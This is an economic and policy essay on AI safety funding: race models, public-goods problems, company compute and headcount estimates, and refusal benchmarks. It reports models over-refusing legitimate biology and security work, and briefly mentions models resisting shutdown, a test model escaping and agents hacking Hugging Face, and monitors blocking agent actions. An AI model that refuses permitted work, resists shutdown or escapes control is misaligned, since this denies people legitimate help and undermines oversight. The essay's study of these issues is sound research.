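*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares putting more resources into safety with limiting the speed of AI development. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on how much computing power each lab may devote to making models more capable stretches the transition to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead, five times the baseline share, lowers the chance only to about 54%. A lab that slows down alone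 achieves much less than the common limit, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. If the journey at full speed takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that choice. His results therefore show what would follow if competition were that strong, and someone who doubts that it is has little reason to accept them.

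Some experimental evidence suggests that people race in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A player was much more likely to choose the unsafe option if the rival had just done so. Raising the player's own risk appeared to discourage unsafe choices, but this effect was smaller and not statistically significant. A game with modest stakes is weak evidence about executives, though the results fit the idea that people respond more to rivals than to the danger itself.

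AI companies' behaviour fits the models too. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Any of them could have slowed down alone, but their proposals mostly relied on collaboration and government rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did commit his company to admitting outside safety evaluators, but this slows it down only a little. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may want common rules for selfish reasons, because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

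Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that under common rules a handful of labs in one country would be agreeing among themselves how fast the technology may advance. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed that month commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the companies would race as fast as before.

### What one country gains by paying

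Governments could impose such limits or pay for the research themselves, but they face an externality too. A lower risk of global catastrophe is a global public good because every country benefits from it and no country can exclude those that didn't pay.

Suppose that each dollar spent on AI safety research prevents $3 of expected harm worldwide, spread in proportion to the size of each economy. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it gets back 75 cents for each dollar it spends. China and the European Union, with about a sixth each, get back 50 cents. Each country loses on every dollar it contributes, although the world as a whole gets back $3. If all countries shared a $100 billion programme in proportion to their economies, the United States would pay $25 billion and avoid $75 billion of expected harm. But if it withdrew while the others kept paying, it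 would save $25 billion and lose only $18.75 billion of that benefit, so it would still be tempted to leave.

But if each dollar spent on prevention averted $10 of harm, the American share would be $2.50, and the United States would profit even if it paid alone. The chemicals that destroy the ozone layer were a similar case. Before the 1987 treaty restricting them, the EPA estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country took part.

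Jones's estimate suggests that AI safety may be worth funding for the benefit to Americans alone, because he counts only what they would pay to avoid their own deaths and still arrives at over $310 billion a year. If he is even roughly right, free riding can't explain why American spending is so much lower. There must be other reasons, and one might be rivalry with another country. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Los Angeles Times that the international cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" at present. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. If they are right, the United States would lose much less by being cautious than politicians assume.

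### Voters and the disasters that never happen

Domestic politics can also discourage spending on prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, with about one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. They did not reward spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hazard planning. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

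Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced damage by about $7 within the next four-year election cycle and by about $15 in total. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error allows for roughly $1.60 to $13 within the cycle. They also acknowledge that it is an average, and that the best project the government was still ignoring would have done somewhat less. A government could spend a good deal more before an extra dollar prevented only a dollar of damage, but nobody can work out the right budget from the $15 figure.

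They then tested several explanations. Voters didn't reward prevention projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the lack of credit wasn't just because politicians left office before projects finished. Large projects won no votes either, so the problem wasn't that voters noticed only the biggest ones. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Debris removal and other collective relief won none. Voters may therefore favour relief over prevention mainly because relief can pay them directly, which AI safety research doesn't do.

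Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that voters are to blame for low spending on disaster prevention. In two national surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even at the expense of other programmes, and said they would reward candidates for it. Gilens and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which the typical respondent, asked to divide $100 million, gave 48% to preparedness. Its actual share was about 6% in Healy and Malhotra's records. Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. However, only measures that someone thought could win are likely to have reached the ballot.

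The researchers suspect that voters rarely hear about prevention and that politicians underestimate how much voters want it. The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but can't reward politicians for work they don't know about. In that case, politicians who publicised their spending on prevention might get some credit for it.

Publicity has a limited effect because people cannot see the harm that a successful defence prevents. Healy and Malhotra point out that nobody can observe how bad a flood would have been without the levee. The clearest example may be the "millennium bug", a fault that threatened to make older computers misread the year 2000. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs worldwide, little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth. Some countries that had done much less also had little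 trouble, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. Shavell's model helps to explain why the work still attracted money. A bank whose computers failed would have lost its own business, so it had a strong reason to pay for repairs.

Unprecedented risks have a further disadvantage, which Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, called the "tragedy of the uncommons" in a 2016 article of that name. In a tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as fish, and can watch it run down. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they tend to underestimate disasters so rare that nobody has seen one. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a threat to a billion people doesn't feel a thousand times worse than a threat to a million. And courts can't deter a disaster that would destroy them,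 which extends the judgment-proof problem to developers rich enough to pay damages.

### When dread opens the purse

Some rare dangers attract a lot of money. The United States increased its spending on domestic security by over $1 trillion in the ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart. They estimated that the increase, by then about $75 billion a year, would be worth its cost only if it stopped around 1,667 attacks a year (more than four a day) like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010.

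A defender of the spending could reply that it was meant to prevent something far worse than a car bomb. Suppose a nuclear attack on a city would cost $5 trillion. Then spending $75 billion a year would be justified if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by 1.5 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from airport screening, but whether the spending is justified still depends on the worst case, about which there is almost no data. Defenders of strict biology filters make a similar argument.

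Fear of one risk can also take money away from preventing others. Healy and Malhotra found that federal preparedness spending rose from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three years before the 2004 one. But this included grants to fire departments that were mostly meant for terrorism. Without them, spending fell from $1.59 to $0.53, leaving less money to prepare for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes in the years before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

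Nuclear power has had both too much safety spending and too little. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen blamed ever-tightening safety rules for quadrupling the cost of building a reactor, and estimated that the added safety cost about $2.5 billion per life saved. Cohen was an advocate of nuclear power, and Heinzerling's work on Morrall's table gives reason to be wary of figures that large, so the true number may be much lower. Even so, few industries have spent so much on preventing a rare accident. Yet Fukushima lacked a tsunami defence that its own engineers had calculated it needed. High total spending on the safety of a dreaded technology doesn't guarantee that the money goes to its worst weakness.

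American reactor owners also have an unusual reason to care about each other's safety. If an accident at one plant causes damage beyond that plant's insurance, the owners of all the others must help pay. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up a body that inspects every plant, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. The industry as a whole therefore bears much of the cost of the harm that one owner could do to others. AI companies have no comparable system for sharing the cost of an accident.

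People can take a catastrophic risk seriously and fund work on it without panicking, as they did with asteroids. In 1994, astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. Four years later, NASA promised Congress that it would find 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, and it did so by about 2011. The search was cheap, one agency was responsible for it, and no industry stood to lose from it.

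| Danger | Vivid example | Who answers for it | Who pays | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism after 2001 | Recent, with an enemy to blame | The president and a new department | Taxpayers and travellers | Very heavy spending |
| American reactors after 1979 | Three Mile Island | A dedicated regulator and the plants' owners | Owners and their customers | Heavy spending, strict rules |
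| Floods and storms | Frequent, soon forgotten elsewhere | Federal, state and local officials | Taxpayers | Generous relief, thin preparedness |
| Asteroids before 1994 | None | Nobody in particular | Nobody | Almost nothing |
| Asteroids after 1998 | A comet striking Jupiter | NASA | Taxpayers, very little | A modest programme that worked |

Spending on a risk depends only weakly on how large the danger is. A risk tends to attract money when people can picture it, when an official or company will be blamed for it, and when the people demanding protection don't pay most of the cost of that protection. It tends to be underfunded when it has no precedent, when the harm would fall on outsiders, and when the people who could reduce it would lose ground to rivals by doing so. Overfunding becomes likely if the blame is intense and nobody compares the cost of protection with the benefit.

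The risk of losing control over a future AI system has almost none of the features that attract money, while dangerous chatbot answers have most of them. No one has seen such a loss of control on a large scale, the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company building the system, and guarding against it may make the company lose its lead.

The escape of OpenAI's test model into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the public a vivid example of one kind of failure and a named company to blame, so spending on containment should rise. But the record of disaster preparedness after 2001 suggests that companies may pay for it by cutting safety work that has no vivid example yet, such as research on how models acquire their goals.

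## What the spending records show

None of the leading AI companies publishes a safety budget, so we can't use company budgets to check whether AI safety is as short of money as those theories predict. The evidence consists of one company's estimate for one week in July, some figures the same company gave to investors, and counts that outsiders compiled from public web pages.

### Anthropic's 6%

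Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, estimates that safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish the same measurement regularly.

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests as examples of safety work. It is unclear from these examples whether the 6% includes the classifiers that screen customers' requests or the monitors that check Anthropic's own agents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls its estimate conservative and acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure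 because some safety research depends more on people than on machines.

A single week is also a short sample. Suppose one large training run takes up 40% of research compute in July and ends in August. If nothing else changes, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% without anyone doing more safety work.

Anthropic gave a second figure, 12%, and journalists disagree about what it means. According to Infobae and The Indian Express, 12% is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which Anthropic's own agents carry out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today seem to read it the same way, though their wording is ambiguous. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic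 says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring", a term that describes only part of the work.

Most accounts favour the first reading, but the one in EconoTimes is plausible. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting research agents' compute, which would require knowing how much they use now. If the first reading is right, agents used at most half of the research compute, because 12% of any larger share would exceed 6% of the total. The accounts don't settle which reading is right, so the 6% is the safer figure to use.

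### What investors learned

In June 2026, Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, the disclosure document a company must file to sell shares to the public. It made a version public in October. About 80 of the draft's 261 pages of main text dealt with risks, including models that resist being shut down. But the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express, which relied on Reuters' reading of it. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were not yet clear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

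The public version contains more about compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks the bill down as follows, with its own estimates in the last two rows:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
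| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

None of these categories is specifically for safety. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource that all its work shares, and does not explain how it decides the split.

Together, the two sources give a rough figure of $360 million for half a year (6% of $5.93 billion), or 2% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the same months. The true number could be lower, because some of the $5.93 billion pays for staff who use Claude in their ordinary work. It could also be higher, because Anthropic considers the 6% conservative and the figure excludes safety researchers' salaries.

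Research compute grew about fivefold in a year, so safety's share could have fallen while spending on it rose. If the share had fallen from 12% in early 2025 to 6% in early 2026, spending on safety compute would still have grown about two and a half times. Critics who say the share is shrinking and companies that say their budgets are growing may therefore both be right.

Outside estimates of these companies' finances can be far off. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion and expected this to be close to the final figure. The figure in the draft prospectus was $12.65 billion, about 30% higher. Epoch AI also broke down the spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Its breakdown separates research compute, other compute,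 staff and "other", but has no safety category either.

### The 20% pledge and the one-third proposal

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published nothing comparable to Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI did make a promise that outsiders could in principle have checked. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this effort over the next four years.

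The pledge covered only compute "secured to date", so it was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and then used 2,000 over the four years, the pledge would have amounted to 20 units, or 1% of what it used. The pledge also did not specify how much the team would receive in any one year.

OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI never came close to providing the promised amount and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

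That August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. These efforts can include ChatGPT's filters, which were never the superalignment team's job, so OpenAI could meet the new promise without giving alignment research anything extra. It has not published the numbers that would show whether it has kept either promise.

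The best-known spending target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and some two dozen colleagues. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They chose a third because it would be comparable to what these organisations spend on making AI more capable. They did not calculate what the money would achieve, and finding the best share requires an economic model.

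Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that target. The 6% is a share of compute, while a research budget also includes salaries, and safety research may need relatively more people. But salaries are unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving customers. A third of that $7 billion is $2.3 billion. If safety also took 6% of research compute in 2025, that accounts for only $0.25 billion. To reach a third, Anthropic would have had to spend 72% of the remaining $2.9 billion on safety, though that money also paid its lawyers and sales staff.

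The proposal counts more work as safety research than most companies would, including defences against AI-enabled attacks and tools to detect influence operations. A definition this broad would raise Anthropic's share by an unknown amount.

### Counting people and papers

When the AI companies declined to tell Olson how many people worked on safety, she asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to find out. According to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

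Glass.ai's broad criteria raised the count by including fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). But the method lowered the count by missing anyone whose safety work does not appear in public sources. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" its number, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three companies supplied a better one.

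The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including salespeople and accountants. If only half of the 11,000 did technical work, safety staff would make up nearly 7% of technical staff. Headcounts also go out of date quickly. Olson's column appeared in March, and Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of three companies' publications, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. Gemini, an AI model, classified each as safety or not from its title alone. Safety's share had clearly fallen over the years at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. This surprised Finke, because many people in the field regard Anthropic as the company that cares most about safety.

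Finke doubts that the result measures what matters, and commenters gave good reasons to agree. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate website that was not included in the count, which might account for some of the fall. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers the share of its papers that are about safety. Companies also rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals could use it, but they are often willing to share safety findings. A company could therefore publish mostly safety papers while nearly all its researchers worked on something else.

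Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of all AI publications, including those from universities, concern safety. Counting publications avoids some of the problems with company blogs, but it gives a short paper on a chatbot's politeness the same weight as a year's work by a large team.

### Public and charitable money

Governments seldom separate safety from other AI spending in their published budgets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American public investment in AI at about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same period, $1.6 billion of it in the United Kingdom. These totals cover all kinds of AI, so anyone estimating safety spending has to add it up funder by funder.

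| Funder | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Each year | Tests of companies' models, research and grants |
| The Alignment Project, led by the same institute | £27 million by early 2026 | Grants over several years | Alignment research, partly with money from companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | 2024 budget, with spending levels mostly carried over into 2025 | Model tests and technical standards |
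| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | About $40 million on offer | One call for proposals in 2025 | Technical safety research |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million | 2025 grant round | Mostly AI, with some other global risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged in October 2025 | No fixed end date | Health research and "AI resilience", with no published split |

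Without the OpenAI Foundation, these amounts total roughly $200 million. The sum mixes annual spending with one-time offers, and it may count some British funds twice. It also omits smaller charities, the European Union and universities' own spending. Even if the true total were twice as large, it would only slightly exceed the $360 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in half a year. Companies therefore probably account for most of the world's safety spending, and their spending is the hardest for outsiders to see.

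Charitable funding may grow quickly. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus describes a special class of voting shares that employees receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If the company sells shares at the $2 trillion valuation it is reportedly seeking, those pledges could be worth far more than any grant in the table except the OpenAI Foundation's. Nobody knows how much of the money would go to AI safety.

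These uncertainties matter less to the underfunding complaint than they might seem to. Even on the generous assumption that five companies each spent as much on safety compute as Anthropic appears to, and that salaries doubled the bill, the total would be about $7 billion a year. That is roughly 2% of the $310 billion that Jones considers the minimum for the United States alone. Better records won't close that gap, but it is evidence of underfunding only if one accepts Jones's reasoning.

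### What can be recovered about the split

Testing the over-polishing complaint requires knowing how each company divides its safety money among misuse safeguards, alignment research, security (protecting models and systems from intruders) and oversight of its own agents. No company publishes this breakdown. Glass.ai's single total of 373 people includes those who align models with human values, those who secure them, and those who try to keep chatbots from worsening users' psychosis. The British Alignment Project has one of the clearest labels in the record, but its £27 million is a small sum.

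Anthropic has published how much oversight work it does but not what that work costs. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor reviewed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 records a week for a further automated check, and about 50 of those reach a person.

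Checking a billion decisions must use a good deal of compute, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much, or how that compares with the compute used to screen customers' requests for dangerous biology. Reviewing fifty cases a week would need only a few people if each case takes hours rather than days, so human review probably costs very little in salaries.

A budget would not show everything a company gives up for safety. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The pause delayed valuable work, but an accountant would not record it as a safety expense. An annual budget would also leave out temporary staff moves between teams, such as the one Anthropic made before it launched Fable 5.

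Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen have proposed a system that could fill some of these gaps. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they want each company to keep a database of all its computing jobs, with the chip-hours and purpose of each. Their sample database has a category for monitoring, separate from research, and an entry for a misuse classifier. If companies kept such records honestly, outsiders could see how much compute went to filters and how much to watching agents.

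The proposal is mainly meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, so Dean and Larsen care most about separating research that makes models more capable from everything else. They expect companies under pressure to find loopholes in the basic method, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of six percentage points in a safety figure could be as large as the entire share that Anthropic reports.

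### Why the labels are unreliable

Even an honest company would struggle to fill in such a database, because much safety work also improves the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, developed a version of the method in 2017. Five years later it helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a mass market. A manager could reasonably label this kind of training as either safety or product development. Product work can also improve safety, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is both easier to sell and less likely to cause an accident.

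Reported safety spending can depend heavily on which work is labeled as safety. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research. Six go to work that everyone would call safety, and another 15 go to training that makes the model both more helpful and better behaved. The company can report a safety share of 6% or 21% for the same work. If a rule required 20%, it would have an obvious reason to report 21%. The minimum safety share in Gan's model would also work only if the label were reliable.

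Companies also describe their work differently to different audiences. Anthropic has reason to show the public that it invests in safety when it warns about the dangers of fast AI development, but in a prospectus it has to reassure investors. thezvi concludes that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus. This is one commentator's judgement, but it suggests being careful when comparing figures that a company gives to different readers.

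The overlap with product work also makes the totals harder to interpret as evidence of neglect. Shavell's model implies that companies will neglect the work they would drop if they cared only about profit, which excludes anything that makes an AI model more useful. Nobody has published a count of only the work likely to be neglected, and at Anthropic it would presumably be smaller than a broad count of safety work.

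## What refusal benchmarks show about lost legitimate use

Filters are easier to examine than budgets because researchers can send a model a fixed set of requests and count how many it refuses, a test called a refusal benchmark. Four studies from 2026, three in biology and one in computer security, used refusal benchmarks to estimate how much legitimate work the filters stop.

### How a refusal benchmark works

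Specialists usually write the test requests and decide in advance which ones a model should answer and which it should refuse. Researchers send each request to each model several times, because a model may answer on one try and refuse on the next. Other AI models often sort the replies into answers and refusals. Researchers then calculate the shares of dangerous and legitimate requests that each model refuses. A model can refuse every dangerous request by refusing everything, so the gap between the two shares is more informative than the first alone. This gap, called Youden's J, is 1 for a model that separates the two kinds of request perfectly and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often.

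*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group sets nearly the same protein-design task for three different targets. In one group, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin made by staphylococcus bacteria. The researchers gave each prompt five times to each of 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

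| Model | Refused, harmless human target | Refused, high-risk target | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 would be the safest model in the study if refusals were the only measure, but it refused harmless tasks almost as often as risky ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for refusals but was the best at distinguishing risky tasks from harmless ones.

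Weidener and colleagues classed a target as high-risk if it was a toxin or came from a tightly regulated organism. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so some of what the Claude models refused in this group was probably legitimate work. The team acknowledges that it can't say which of these refusals were correct. It also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful purpose. The Claude models refused these every time, while Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1% of the time.

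### Different questions, different answers

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, tested far more models and found much less over-blocking. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, 398 that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous prompts. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%. The harmless prompts that the strictest models refused were mostly about dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls wrongful refusal "a minority failure mode".

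GPT-5.5's refusal rate depended heavily on the questions used to test it. The model refused 58% of the harmless tasks in RefusalBench but no more than about 2% of the harmless questions in BioTIER. BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, like those a student might ask, while RefusalBench's tasks require detailed design plans. The same model could therefore refuse a protein engineer far more often than a student.

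Kimi K2.6 refused over 90% of the harmless tasks in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. Weidener and colleagues reached most of their models through intermediary services, and a filter or fault at one of those might explain the difference. Neither study establishes the cause, so the 94.6% at the top of the RefusalBench range may not reflect the model's own behavior.

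### What another round of tightening buys

If the over-polishing complaint is right, wrongful refusals should grow faster than correct ones as a filter gets stricter. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the share of harmless RefusalBench tasks that the model refused rose from 33% to 77%. Refusals of high-risk targets could not rise because they were already at 100%. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, 21 of them with harmless targets, and answered none that 4.6 had refused.

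BioTIER's dangerous questions are harder, which leaves room for improvement, and Opus 4.7 did improve slightly on them. It refused 95.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 94.1%, or five or six more out of 398. But the share of harmless prompts it answered fell to 78.7%, while most of the other strict Claude models answered between 86% and 89%, a difference of at least 11 prompts out of 144. The next version, Opus 4.8, again answered more of the harmless prompts and still refused 94.9% of the dangerous ones.

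Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro started from a much weaker position, refusing 45.5% of dangerous prompts when Marshall and colleagues tested it in May 2026. When they tested it again on 2 July, it refused 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had apparently put a filter in front of the model, since almost all of the July refusals came from outside the model.

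Together these cases look like Breyer's last ten percent. Gemini gained 28 points of protection with almost no loss of legitimate use, while Opus 4.7 gained about one point with a substantial loss of legitimate use for biologists. Two models from different companies can't establish a general curve. Neither benchmark includes jailbreaks, so if Anthropic made Opus 4.7 stricter to resist them, any gain would not appear in these numbers.

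The same studies show that even strict filters can leave a large gap in safeguards. The four models that refused most often in BioTIER shared one weak subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. That subject accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts each of them answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. Closing this gap would probably do more good than blocking more borderline questions.

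### Wording and danger

A strict filter could do little harm to honest users if it responded to danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that had data files to work on. It includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. In one routine task, the user wants proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which is a step towards an antivenom. In one hidden-hazard task, the user asks how to produce the protein in an attached file, and the agent can discover that it is a toxin only by analysing the file.

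The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from a company's filter before the model had done any work. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

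Wintermute and colleagues designed the test to expose this weakness by filling the routine tasks with words such as "pathogen" and keeping such words out of the hazardous ones. The gap therefore shows that the filters missed dangers not visible in the text, but it doesn't measure how often they go wrong in ordinary use. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which the team takes as a sign that both kinds of refusal respond to wording. The correlation could equally mean that some companies are stricter than others.

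Asking a model to judge whether a task is safe may help somewhat. When the researchers did this, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were just given the task. But GPT-5.5 also became more likely to reject legitimate work, and in one set-up the model itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks. These results rest on a small sample because the filters had already blocked so many tasks.

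Models also refuse legitimate requests in computer security. They refused 12.2% of the student competition prompts that Campbell and colleagues collected, all of which were authorised defensive work. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the rest. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and none of the requests about reading system logs.

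These figures come from three models released in 2024, so they may not describe current ones. Keywords also explain fewer refusals than the ratio suggests. The percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of prompts without them. Campbell and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a version given only keywords and claims of permission scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused prompts that resembled harmful ones in meaning, as defenders' questions often do.

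RefusalBench also suggests that refusals depend on more than keywords. When the target was a harmless human protein, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict its structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. The system apparently distinguishes between studying a protein and making something new with it. That distinction makes sense for dangerous proteins, but it is hard to see what it achieves for harmless ones.

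### Why a model cannot read intent

A model that sees only the text cannot tell a defender from an attacker who asks the same question, however well it understands the subject. Better filters can be trained to recognize questions that are harmless whoever asks them, which would fix many of the refusals in RefusalBench. For questions that are useful to both defenders and attackers, the model would also need information about the person asking.

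Users can try to supply that information, but they can easily lie. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8% of prompts in which the student mentioned being authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%. Honest explanations increased refusals, perhaps because people who write jailbreaks so often claim to be security researchers. The models refused 50% of prompts that combined alarming words with a claim of permission, but that figure seems to come from only about ten prompts.

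Weidener and colleagues told five of the models that the user was a qualified biomedical researcher doing approved work. This and three other changes to the models' instructions shifted the overall refusal rate of the two Claude models in this group by less than seven percentage points. This frustrates real researchers, but a filter that anyone could switch off with one sentence would provide little protection.

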